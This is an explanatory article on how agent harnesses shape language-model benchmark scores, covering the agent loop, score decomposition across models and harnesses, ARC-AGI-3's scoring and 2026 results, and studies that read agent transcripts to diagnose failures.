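# How frontier language models perform as agents in interactive environments, and how much depends on the harness

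## Models, harnesses and what an agent's score measures

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. On its own it cannot open a file, press a key or keep a record of earlier sessions. To let it act, developers connect it to a program called a *harness*, which describes the current situation to the model, reads its reply, carries out the action the reply specifies and reports the result. The harness repeats these steps until the task ends. Many papers call it a *scaffold* or *scaffolding*. A model together with its harness is an *agent*, such as the coding assistants Claude Code and Codex.

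Researchers test agents in interactive environments such as computer games, software repositories and hospital web portals. Each action changes the state of the task, so the agent has to observe the result and adjust. A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, normally lists its results by model, although every model ran inside a harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the choice among "frontier" models, the strongest of the day. This claim needs empirical testing, and stating it precisely requires defining some terms.

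### One turn of the loop

Take an agent playing a text adventure in which a blue door needs a three-digit code. One turn, meaning one pass through the loop, runs like this:

1. Observation: the game returns a line of text, which places the player in a hallway before a blue door with a keypad. The harness collects it.
2. Context assembly: the harness builds a request out of its standing instructions (the system prompt), a list of permitted actions, whatever history it has kept, and the new observation.
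3. Model call: the harness sends the request, and the model replies that it knows the code and wants to enter 471.
4. Parsing: the harness searches the reply for a command in the expected format and extracts it.
5. Action: the harness passes the command to the game, perhaps after checking that the rules permit it. The door opens.
6. State update: the harness adds the move and its outcome to the record and deducts one move from the budget.
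7. Stopping rule: the harness ends the run if the player has won or the budget has run out. Otherwise the loop begins again.

Only the model call belongs to the model. The game supplies the response to the command, and the harness does everything else.

Small design choices in the harness can decide whether a run succeeds. If the model writes a tool command with a stray comma, a strict parser records a failure and a permissive one recovers the command, so the same reply can fail in one harness and succeed in another. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, list this as one way that scores reflect the software around the model. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, notes that a run can end for reasons including a step limit (a step is one pass through the loop), a spending cap, a safety stop or a person pressing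 Stop, and that unless the reason is recorded, a finished run looks the same as a dead one. Some harnesses also add stages to the loop. The one in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) checks after every tool result whether the accumulated history has grown too long.

### A formal definition

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, define a harness h as a triple of procedures (C_h, U_h, T_h). Let m be the model, x the task, and s_t the state at turn t, which comprises the history, files, any plan, the condition of the environment and the remaining budget. As long as T_h(s_t) = 0, the harness repeats three operations:

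```
c_t = C_h(s_t)
a_t ~ π_m( · | c_t )
(o_t, s_{t+1}) ~ U_h( · | s_t, a_t ; x )
```

C_h builds the context c_t from the state. The model, written as a probability distribution π_m over replies, produces the reply a_t. U_h carries out the action in the environment, collects the observation o_t and updates the state. T_h determines when to stop. An agent is the pair (m, h), and the scoring rule applies to the whole sequence of events the pair produces. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the harness into six components (observation, context, control, action, state and verification), but C_h, U_h and T_h are enough to locate most design choices.

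In the second line of the loop, the model's reply is conditioned only on the context c_t, so a fact that is in the state but not in the context cannot influence the reply. Error recovery and coherence over a long run therefore depend on the harness, but they also depend on the model, because its replies enter the state. Zhang and colleagues go too far when they conclude from the limit on context that both are properties of the harness alone. A model that writes good notes to itself can make up for a harness that keeps little of the history in the context, and models differ in how well they do this. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an account of one model's play in puzzle games, describes unusually precise and dense notes, written in a shorthand that the model devised during play.

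### What carries over to the next turn

Suppose the door code appeared on a poster on turn 3, and the agent reaches the door on turn 90. A model's *context window* is the most text and images it can take into account at once. If the window holds only sixty turns of this game, the harness cannot send all ninety.

*Truncation* drops the oldest messages. The poster is dropped early, so the model reaches the keypad without the code. *Compaction* replaces the old history with a summary, usually written by the model, and the code survives if the summary includes it. *Notes* are text that the model puts in its visible replies to carry information forward, such as "blue door 471" on turn 3. As Lencevicius (2026) points out in *When the harness decides success*, truncation eventually drops the reply containing the note too, so the note lasts only as long as the model keeps restating it.

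Current models produce private reasoning before they reply, and a harness can either discard that reasoning or keep it available on later turns, which is called *retained reasoning*. Suppose that on turn 12 the model works out privately that the levers reverse the map, but its reply contains only the command to pull one. If the harness discards the reasoning, the record on turn 13 shows that the model pulled the lever but not why. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a model in that position, which had to work out the game again with each action. Retaining the reasoning can make a harness less neutral, because some providers return it only in an opaque form and the harness then has to use that provider's own message format.

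*Tools* are actions, such as running code or searching the web, that the harness adds to the environment's own moves. With a tool for writing files, the agent can save the number 471 to disk on turn 3 and read it back on turn 90.

How much forgetting a fact hurts an agent depends on whether the agent can observe it again. If truncation removes the code on the poster, the player can recover the code with some extra moves by walking back, unless the poster has burned. Lencevicius makes the same distinction, and adds that facts the agent derived during the run, such as how the levers behave, often can't be observed again.

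### Why "without scaffolding" still means a harness

Evaluators sometimes report results for a model with no harness. The clearest case is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, states that official scores use no harness because a future general intelligence should not need task-specific help from people who know the games. However, the setup it describes includes three harness components, a C_h, a U_h and a T_h. A fixed system prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and has to win. There is a parsing rule (the last action in the reply is the move) and a memory rule ("Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn"). The model has no tools, and a run ends when the agent has spent five times the human median number of actions on a level.

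The disagreement is partly about words, since the paper uses "harness" for something designed with the task in mind. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, has since changed its usage and calls the minimal setup the Standard harness in its testing policy. The setup has also changed. The version that Lencevicius tested in October 2026 instructs the model to "Include any context you want to carry forward in your reply", which invites note-taking more explicitly than the March wording did.

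Every test involves choices of this kind. Someone has to write a prompt, even if it is one sentence long, pick a format for observations, and decide what carries over to the next turn. A grid of numbers is a different input from a picture of the same screen, and carrying nothing over is also a choice, one that makes the task much harder. Harnesses vary widely in practice. Zhu and colleagues compare two for the same kind of tool use, one with a prompt of about 200 words that fixes an output format, the other with about 2,000 words of worked examples and planning procedure. A harness with a generic prompt, little memory support and no task-specific help is accurately called a "minimal harness".

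### Early history

The loop took its present form in 2022 and 2023, with models that developers have since replaced. In 2022 Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, a method in which the model alternates written reasoning with actions and reads the result of each action. Zhu and colleagues report that agent systems have largely converged on it. ARC Evals, which was later renamed METR and is unrelated to ARC-AGI-3, was among the first groups to test such agents for dangerous abilities. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) at ARC Evals built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and gave them twelve tasks, from finding a password on a disk to running a phishing attack. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. Even the harness that the group made as simple as possible prompted the model to reason step by step,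 ran its commands, saved long outputs to a file and dropped early actions when the context overflowed. The group warned that its results described these four agents and did not set an upper limit on what the models could do, because somebody might write better scaffolding. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBench*, then ran 29 models through eight environments, trimming each history to about 3,500 tokens (words or fragments of words) and inserting a notice of how many messages were missing.

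### Splitting a score into its parts

The warning applies to every agent benchmark, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose that two models each attempt the same tasks in two harnesses, with these pass rates (the share of tasks completed):

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Model B | 50% | 45% | 47.5% |
| Mean | 45% | 52.5% | 48.75% |

A benchmark that used only harness 1 would correctly show B ahead by 10 percentage points, and one that used only harness 2 would correctly show A ahead by 15.

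Wang and colleagues split a score y into an overall mean μ and four further terms:

```
y = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh + ε
```

The model effect α_m is the model's average score across harnesses, minus μ. For A it is 50 − 48.75 = +1.25 points. The harness effect β_h is the harness's average score across models, minus μ, which is +3.75 for harness 2. The interaction γ_mh is what remains of the pair's average after subtracting μ and those two effects, and it measures how well the harness suits that particular model. The last term, ε, is the score of one run minus the pair's average over repeated runs. Leaving out ε, A's score in harness 2 breaks down as 60 = 48.75 + 1.25 + 3.75 + 6.25.

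The interaction between model and harness is 6.25 points, five times the model effect. In a two-by-two table, the models' ranking flips between harnesses whenever the interaction is larger than the model effect. By sums of squares over the four cells, the model accounts for about 3% of the total variation, the harness for 26% and the interaction for 71%.

Estimating ε requires repeated runs. With one run per cell, the formula gives ε = 0 and any luck in the runs is hidden in the other three terms, so a reversed ranking might reflect only two lucky runs. Single runs are still common because agent runs are expensive. ARC Prize's policy is to use one run and not to average.

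The shares also depend on which models are compared. If both of B's scores were 40 points lower, at 10% and 5%, the model's share of the variation would rise from 3% to 89%, even though switching harness would change each model's score by the same amount as before. The claim by Zhang and colleagues is therefore narrower than it sounds, because they restrict it to models of comparable ability, which reduces the model's share. Wang and colleagues ran five openly downloadable models, all well below the frontier, in five harnesses. They attributed 58% of the variation to the model, 12% to the harness, 12% to the interaction between the two and 18% to run-to-run noise. These shares would also have been different with a different selection of models.

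One proposed remedy is to use the same harness for every model. Zhu and colleagues compare this to a wind tunnel, where engineers fix the speed and density of the air so that only the wing varies. A fixed harness makes a comparison repeatable, but in the table above, whether A or B ranks first depends on which harness is chosen as the standard. The analogy therefore holds only where the interaction between model and harness is small. Zhang and colleagues accept a fixed harness if the ranking is taken to apply only to that harness, and offer a grid of several models in several harnesses as the alternative. Someone choosing a product wants the best available pair of model and harness, here A in harness 2, and has little use for an average over harnesses that nobody would pick.

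### What each kind of evidence can answer

A full grid with reruns in every cell would measure all the terms together, but it is rarely affordable. Running GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 alone cost about $26,000 at the model's highest reasoning setting in the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize. Most studies therefore vary one factor and hold the rest fixed, so they measure different quantities and their results need not agree.

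| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| One minimal harness for all models | How far do models get with little help, and how do they compare under equal conditions? |
| Transcripts of individual runs | Where did a run go wrong, and in what way? |
| Reruns with nothing changed | How far does a score move by chance, and how often does an agent succeed every time? |
| Ablations, which add or remove one component | What did that component contribute, for this model on these tasks? |
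| Swaps of whole harnesses around one model | How much does the choice of a complete agent product change the result? |
| Long runs in public, such as streamed video games | What happens over very many turns, and how much help did the agent receive? |
| Harnesses that the model writes for itself | Can a model supply the memory and tools that a minimal harness leaves out? |

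## Tests with a minimal harness

A minimal harness gives every model the same short prompt and the same bare record of play, so no developer can gain an advantage from better harness software. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, is the best-documented test of this kind. The best score in its Standard harness rose from 0.5% at launch to 79% in November. Interpreting that rise requires knowing what a player has to do in the games and how the scoring rule converts play into a percentage.

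### The games

An ARC-AGI-3 game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colors. The player has up to seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Many games use only some of these. Nothing changes between the player's turns, so quick reactions don't matter. A single action can set off a short animation, which arrives as several frames. People see the grid as a picture, but according to OpenAI, models receive it as text.

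Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. ARC Prize describes one game, code-named tu93, as a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player sees only colored cells and has to find out by experiment which respond to the keys, which block the way and which are dangerous. The designers used only ideas that people grasp without schooling, for instance that objects persist and collide, one thing can be inside another, and some things pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green for "go".

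Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers accepted a level only if random play would win it no more than once in 10,000 tries. They were more lenient with opening levels. For example, random play wins the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 tries.

Of the 135 games, ARC Prize has published 25 as a demonstration and reserves 55 "fully private" games for its prize competition. Official scores for commercial models come from the remaining 55, which are called "semi-private" because commercial models run on their developers' computers, so the games have to be sent there. ARC Prize makes developers agree to keep no data from the tests, but concedes that some leakage is possible over time.

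ARC Prize's documents give conflicting accounts of which games are harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as significantly more difficult than the public ones. The testing policy, which ARC Prize revised after several more rounds of models, describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones, and ARC Prize expects models to score higher on the latter. The policy is the safer guide because ARC Prize had many more results by the time of the revision. Either way, a score on the public games is not comparable with an official one.

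### The human players

ARC Prize recruited members of the public to play candidate games at a testing center in San Francisco. They came for 90-minute sessions and earned $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. The paper reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Each person could attempt a game only once, for up to 30 minutes, and the median attempt took 7.4 minutes. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

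ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games rests on that last rule. It means that somebody solved each game at first sight, which doesn't show how well a typical person does. For the 25 public games, the figures in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. A model that completed every game would therefore do what few, if any, of the participants could have done.

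### How the score works

ARC-AGI-3 measures how many levels an agent completes and how many actions it needs, on the view that an intelligent player learns a new game from little experience. The measure is called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). It counts only actions in the game, so reasoning between moves does not lower a model's score, however long it takes.

For each level l, let h_l be the human baseline and a_l the number of actions the agent took. To find h_l, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed the level by their number of actions and takes the median, using the slower of the two middle players when the number is even. People who failed the level do not enter into it. A game with n levels, of which the agent completed the first k, then receives the score E:

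```
S_l = (h_l / a_l)^2     if the agent completed level l (with an upper limit, see below)
S_l = 0                 otherwise

E = min( (1 + ... + k) / (1 + ... + n) ,  (1·S_1 + ... + n·S_n) / (1 + ... + n) )
```

The benchmark score is the average of E over all games. Because of the square, an agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets a quarter of the credit for the level. Each level's weight is its number, so the fifth level counts five times as much as the tutorial. The first term inside the minimum is a cap, so very fast play on early levels can't make up for later levels the agent never completed.

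Take a five-level game with a human baseline of 10 actions on every level. An agent clears the first three levels in 10, 20 and 40 actions and then gets stuck:

| Level | Weight | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 40 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | 4 | not completed | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | not reached | 0 | 0 |
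| Total | 15 | | | 1.6875 |

The game score is 1.6875 / 15 = 11.25%. The cap is (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40%, so it has no effect here. This agent completed 60% of the levels. Another agent that completed all five, each in three times the human number of actions, would score 11.1%. A low RHAE score alone therefore doesn't show whether an agent understood only part of the game or understood all of it but played slowly.

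The paper uses five levels as a simplification, but the public games have six to ten, so the opening levels count for even less. In a ten-level game, the first three levels together carry 6/55 of the weight, or about 11%.

ARC Prize's documents disagree about the maximum level score. If an agent beats the human baseline, h_l / a_l exceeds 1, and ARC Prize uses a cap to limit how much an unexpected shortcut can add. The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which allows a level score of up to 1.3225. The paper's prose gives the maximum as 115%, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* squares the ratio first and then caps the result at 1.15. The difference matters for agents that are faster than people on most levels. Suppose the baseline is 20 actions on each of five levels, and an agent needs 16 on each of the first four but 40 on the last. The agent scores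 96.5% under the paper's formula and 85% under the documentation's rule. The formula is probably a mistake, since the paper's prose, the documentation and the announcement of the cap all give 115% as the highest level score.

The 115% limit dates from April 2026. At launch, the baseline was the second-best human result on each level and no level could earn more than 100%, so a player who beat the baseline on every level but one still finished below 100%. ARC Prize also found a level where an unlucky early choice put the best score out of reach, so meeting such a strict baseline depended partly on luck. ARC Prize estimated that the new rules raised scores by about half a percentage point.

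Each level's action limit, five times the human median, also affects scores. An agent that runs out of actions on level 2 never reaches level 3, where it might have played well. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the limit's effect negligible because a level that took more than five times the human number of actions would have earned under 4% anyway. That is correct for that level but leaves out the later ones. ARC Prize later observed that frontier models generally play at about human efficiency once they understand how a game works, so a model that learns slowly and then plays well could lose much more than 4%.

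### Scores from March to November 2026

The table lists Standard-harness scores on the semi-private games. The first row gives the best score at launch, and each later score except the last was a record when it appeared.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
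| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |

At launch, the other three companies' models scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for two later models: 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, which scored lower than its predecessor. These differences mean very little, because clearing the tutorial of one six-level game at human pace adds 0.087 percentage points to the total. The gap between 0.5% and 0.18% is therefore equivalent to clearing about four tutorials.

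Scores began to rise in summer. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model completed five public games that no model had beaten before. ARC Prize had time to test it only at its "High" reasoning setting, so its score of 30.2% may understate what it could do in the same harness. For the November models, Mowshowitz (2026) gives a score of 79% for Fable in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and quotes ARC Prize's 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

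Fable's 9-point lead over Astra is too small to show which model would do better on a new set of games. With one run on 55 games and an average near 75%, the standard error from the choice of games alone could be as large as 6 points, and luck within the runs would add to it. The rise from 0.5% to 79% is far too large to be explained by such error.

The harness changed slightly over these months. When ARC Prize announced the Opus 4.8 result, it also mentioned the revised system prompt, which invites note-taking more explicitly. It reported that Opus 4.8 had exceeded the $10,000 spending limit for a test, and said it would introduce a hard limit per game. A spending limit constrains expensive models most. Yet GPT-6 Astra's tests in the Standard harness cost between $26,000 and $50,000, so ARC Prize cannot have held that model to the published limit. Neither change could plausibly explain more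 than a small part of a 78-point rise, but comparisons between neighboring rows of the table are less precise than they look.

Scores depend heavily on how much reasoning ARC Prize requests from the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at the maximum setting and 59.3%, 54.8%, 38.6% and, at "low", 17.5% at lower settings. A table with one score per model does not show this 45-point range. With reasoning switched off, the model scored 35.2%, twice its score at "low". ARC Prize does not explain this result. A model without private reasoning may do its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness carries forward, while a model that reasons a little in private may include less of its thinking in the reply. Some of the difference may also be luck, since there was only one run per setting.

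Since September, ARC Prize has also published scores from the Provider Adapter, which uses each company's own memory features and produces much higher results. ARC Prize's *Results* table lists one score per model without stating which harness produced it. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a comparison widely repeated in news coverage, and previously printed by TNW itself, set GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness.

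### The argument for one common interface

The main argument for a minimal harness in *ARC-AGI-3* is that the benchmark should measure the intelligence of the model, not the intelligence of the people who prepared it. For example, if a team studies the public games, notices that many of them involve steering a piece around obstacles, and adds a path-finding program to its harness, the model's higher score is partly the work of people who had seen the games. ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves, to show how little a score on them proves.

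The paper also reports an experiment in which researchers hired before the launch built harnesses with three of the public games in view. The harnesses were then tested on public games the researchers had not seen. Results with the same frontier model were close to all or nothing. A harness could raise the score from zero to near-perfect on one game and leave it at zero on another, so help tailored to some games did not carry over reliably to the rest. The paper acknowledges that if a model can solve a game once it has the right strategy, its failure in the minimal harness did not come from an inability to read the grid.

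Developers can also build preparation for a test into the system itself. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs, the company that won the separate prize competition, reached 72.56% in December with a system that runs offline. ARC Prize describes the competition entries as purpose-built for its puzzles. The result is close to GPT-6.2 Astra's in the Standard harness, but the two scores measure different things, because Astra is a general model and its harness contained nothing written for these games.

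The official scores are meant to put a model in the position of a person who arrives at the testing center without having heard of the games. Human participants received no strategy briefing or outside tools, and ARC Prize tests models under the same conditions. Using one interface for every model also lets ARC Prize compare companies' models directly, without judging whether one company's memory system is a fairer aid than another's.

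The worry about preparation applies to any harness that contains knowledge of the games, such as the path-finder, but not to general features, such as keeping a model's reasoning from one turn to the next, which help equally with a puzzle game or a spreadsheet. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas from harnesses will move into the companies' own products, as step-by-step reasoning did when it went from a prompting technique to OpenAI's o1 model. Once a feature is in those products, the only remaining reason to leave it out of a test is the need for a common comparison.

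### What the minimal interface takes away

The main objection to testing with a minimal harness is that it can remove something the model relies on. A model trained in a setting where its private reasoning remains available has little reason to copy its conclusions into the visible reply, so it is at a disadvantage in a harness that discards that reasoning. OpenAI raised this objection to GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8%, and noted that commercial developers adapt their harnesses to each model's features and quirks.

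ARC Prize replied that its official scores use a standardized approach without provider-specific settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The article also describes a dispute about whether the interface was equally minimal for all models. ARC Prize may have reached OpenAI's model through an older type of connection that lacked features Claude's had. If so, part of the gap between Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2% came from the harness.

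The human baseline does not establish which harness would be fair. ARC Prize stresses that people and models received the same information, which is true of the instructions. But the participants remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next, without having to fit everything they had worked out into a written message to themselves. A harness that discards reasoning therefore gives the model less than a person has, while one with a code interpreter gives it more, since the participants had neither an interpreter nor a scratch pad.

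In practice, the Standard harness tests both whether a model can work out an unfamiliar game and whether it can write notes good enough to continue from. ARC Prize can reasonably expect both of a general intelligence, but a low score can come from a weakness in either. Better note-taking may also explain some of the rise in scores since March, especially for GPT-6 Astra, whose notes ARC Prize singled out for their precision, but the scores alone can't show how much.

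### Text adventures and older video games

TALES, which Christopher Cui and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies a similarly sparse design to text games. It combines 122 text adventures from five existing collections. Some are synthetic, such as simulated household chores and school science experiments, while others are full games that people wrote for entertainment, including Zork. The harness sends the model a short general prompt and the game history, and the model answers with one command at a time, up to a limit of 100.

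The leading models of early 2025 did well on many of the synthetic games, but none reached 15% on the games written for people. Unlike in ARC-AGI-3, the models did not have to interpret a grid, and the harness supplied the earlier turns, so they did not depend on their own notes. They still made little progress, even though walkthroughs of the famous games are all over the web and are probably in the training data. The low scores somewhat overstate the failure, because a complete solution of Zork takes several hundred commands, so no player could earn full marks in 100. These models are also older than every model in the ARC-AGI-3 series, so their scores are not evidence of how current models would do.

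At about the same time, VideoGameBench, by Alex Zhang and colleagues (2025), gave models the harder task of completing ten commercial video games from the 1990s, using only the screen images and a general description of the controls and goals. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 0.48% of the benchmark. The games ran in real time, so a character could die while the model was generating its reply. In a version that paused the game for each reply, the best result was 1.6%. Slow replies therefore accounted for some of the failure, but models rarely got past the opening of a game even when it paused for them. ARC-AGI-3 avoids the problem of slow replies because its environments don't change between turns.

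### Drawing conclusions from these scores

Success in a minimal harness is strong evidence of a model's own ability. When GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games, nobody had told it the rules or aims, and no tool had searched for solutions for it. The model explored the games and decided what to write down on its own. A richer harness can produce a higher score, but it then takes more work to establish how much of the solution came from the model rather than from the tools or the people who built the harness.

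Failure is much weaker evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% correctly measures that model in that harness, but OpenAI roughly tripled its own scores by changing two memory settings. A minimal-harness score is therefore a lower bound on what a model can do, which matters when judging, for instance, whether it is dangerous. The score also doesn't predict performance at work, where companies give models tools, files and memory, and someone usually states the goal. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of the world.

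Even the order of the best models may change with the harness. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 79% to 70.3% in the Standard harness, but Astra leads by 100% to 97.7% on ARC Prize's results page, which lists their higher scores. This may not be a true reversal, because both gaps are small for single runs and a model cannot score above 100%.

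## What the transcripts show about failure

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each scored below 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. Researchers cannot tell from scores this low whether the models misread the grid, misunderstood the rules, or understood them and planned badly. To find where a run went wrong, they read its transcript, also called a log or replay, in which the harness records what the model received, what it wrote and which actions it took.

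### How researchers read a transcript

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting from a narrow question, because two readers will rarely answer "why did the agent fail?" in the same way. Researchers then write a rubric, which is a set of rules for deciding whether a transcript contains a particular behavior, and refine it on examples. They compare the resulting labels with those of human readers on transcripts not used to write the rubric. Finally, they count how often the behavior occurs in successful and failed runs. If a supposed mistake is just as common in successful runs, it probably does not explain the failures.

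Agent runs can be too long for people to read in bulk, so a language model usually applies the rubric. The model may produce a plausible diagnosis that nothing in the transcript supports. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) covers 800 runs of agents on research tasks. Its judging model had to support each finding with a log line, file name, code identifier or exact value, and a program rejected analyses with too little of this evidence. Such a rule ensures that a diagnosis points to something in the record, but the diagnosis can still be wrong.

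Agents sometimes fail a task because the test itself is faulty. Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent serves simulated airline customers, and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. Some had database errors, and in others the official answer contradicted the policy that the agent had to follow. Across 13 models, agents completed an average of 20.8% of tasks on all five attempts. Without the faulty tasks, the average was 40.0%, which implies that agents had almost never completed those tasks on all five attempts. The search had started from tasks that nearly every agent failed, so removing them was bound to raise the average, but the correction is credible because the researchers also checked each task by hand.

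### ARC Prize's study of 160 replays

*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in May 2026, examines 160 replays of the two models on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize wrote out a winning strategy for each game, then had the coding agents Codex and Claude Code compare the models' reasoning with that strategy and look for patterns across games and between the two models. People checked the findings. The study describes three ways the models failed but does not report how many replays showed each.

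The most common failure was learning what an action did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and pour paint from it to copy a picture in the corner of the screen. By step 4 Opus had worked out that one key turned the container, and by step 6 it had seen another key apply paint. It never combined the two into a plan for copying the picture, and it scored zero.

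Another failure was mistaking the game for a familiar one. In ls20, the player walks to a goal that opens only if a "key", a small figure in the corner, matches it in shape, color and orientation. Stepping on certain floor tiles changes the key. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as Breakout, the arcade game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and scored zero as well. Elsewhere, the models referred to Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong in their reasoning. Such analogies use up actions because the model tests for features of the other game that this one lacks.

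The models also won levels without learning the rules. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough that the mistake didn't matter. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus clicked on each target to "fill" it and never recovered.

*Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) shows how success can leave such a mistake in place. The paper studied a smaller model, a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, in a harness that let it write Python code. In one ls20 run, the model stepped on a plus-shaped tile, saw a flash and concluded that it had collected the plus. In fact, the tile had turned the key, which now matched the goal. Both explanations predicted that the goal would open, so reaching it could not show which was right. The model corrected itself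 several replies later. People playing the same game often stepped on the tile again before going to the goal, and so saw its effect twice.

### Committing too soon and never committing

ARC Prize also found that the two models failed differently. Opus tended to settle quickly on a theory and act on it, even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities and was more likely to mention the right one, but less likely to turn it into a plan. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, Opus recognized the reflection by step 4 and cleared the first level. GPT-5.5 also named the reflection, but then kept proposing that the game was Tetris, Frogger, Pong or the Tower of Hanoi. Judging from these replays, prompting a model to consider more alternatives might help Opus but make GPT-5.5 worse.

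The evidence for this contrast is weaker than the evidence for the individual mistakes. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the normal test, so ARC Prize studied it in an "analysis mode" that encouraged the model to describe how it interpreted the game and what it might try next. This mode may well have led GPT-5.5 to write down more interpretations than it otherwise would have.

The harness may also have contributed. After reading ARC Prize's study, OpenAI examined replays of the later GPT-5.6 Sol and at first saw the same kind of confusion. It traced much of this to the harness, which deleted the model's earlier reasoning and moves. A model that has to start afresh on every turn would look unable to commit. GPT-5.5's replays are consistent with this explanation, but OpenAI did not establish that it applies to them.

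GPT-5.5 did much better with a different harness. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), the agent wrote a program that simulated the game's rules, checked it against the moves recorded so far and used it to plan. GPT-5.5 fully solved 15 of the 25 public games, with an average score of 58%. This shows that the model could turn observations into a working account of a game's rules when the harness led it through the steps. Because the harness supplied the procedure, the result does not show whether GPT-5.5 would have thought of it without help. Results on public games are also a poor guide to official scores.

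### Errors with the whole history in view

Agents sometimes lose track even when the harness deletes none of their history. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 Infocom text adventures from the 1980s. Its harness kept every earlier observation, command and written explanation in context for up to 500 steps, and let the agent return to any earlier point in the game.

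The models still misremembered what they had done. In Zork I, they wrote that they had dropped a matchbook in the Studio, although the history in their context showed that they had dropped it in the Atlantis Room. Some walked in circles or believed they had picked up objects when they had not. In Wishbringer, most models climbed a cliff and then struggled to get down, though they only had to reverse the directions they had taken up. As the history grew, sometimes past 100,000 tokens, the models became more likely to repeat old actions than to devise new plans. Hugging Face's *TextQuests* (2025), a shorter account of the same study, adds that all the frontier models struggled in Zork's maze.

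These errors are attributable to the model, unlike forgetting a door code after truncation, because the harness had supplied the information. Much of GPT-5's difficulty must also have been in solving the puzzles. GPT-5, the best performer, passed 37.8% of the checkpoints on the way to finishing a game, and 70.0% when Phan and colleagues added the official hint booklets to its context. The longer context should, if anything, have made remembering harder.

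### What final scores hid in HAL

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) applied transcript analysis to ordinary work instead of games. The researchers ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, at a cost of about $40,000. They used nine models, all from 2025 or earlier: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and R1, and Gemini 2.0 Flash. HAL connects different harnesses and benchmarks through one interface, runs them in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines and logs every model call. Several benchmarks had more than one harness, so the researchers could also compare scores between harnesses.

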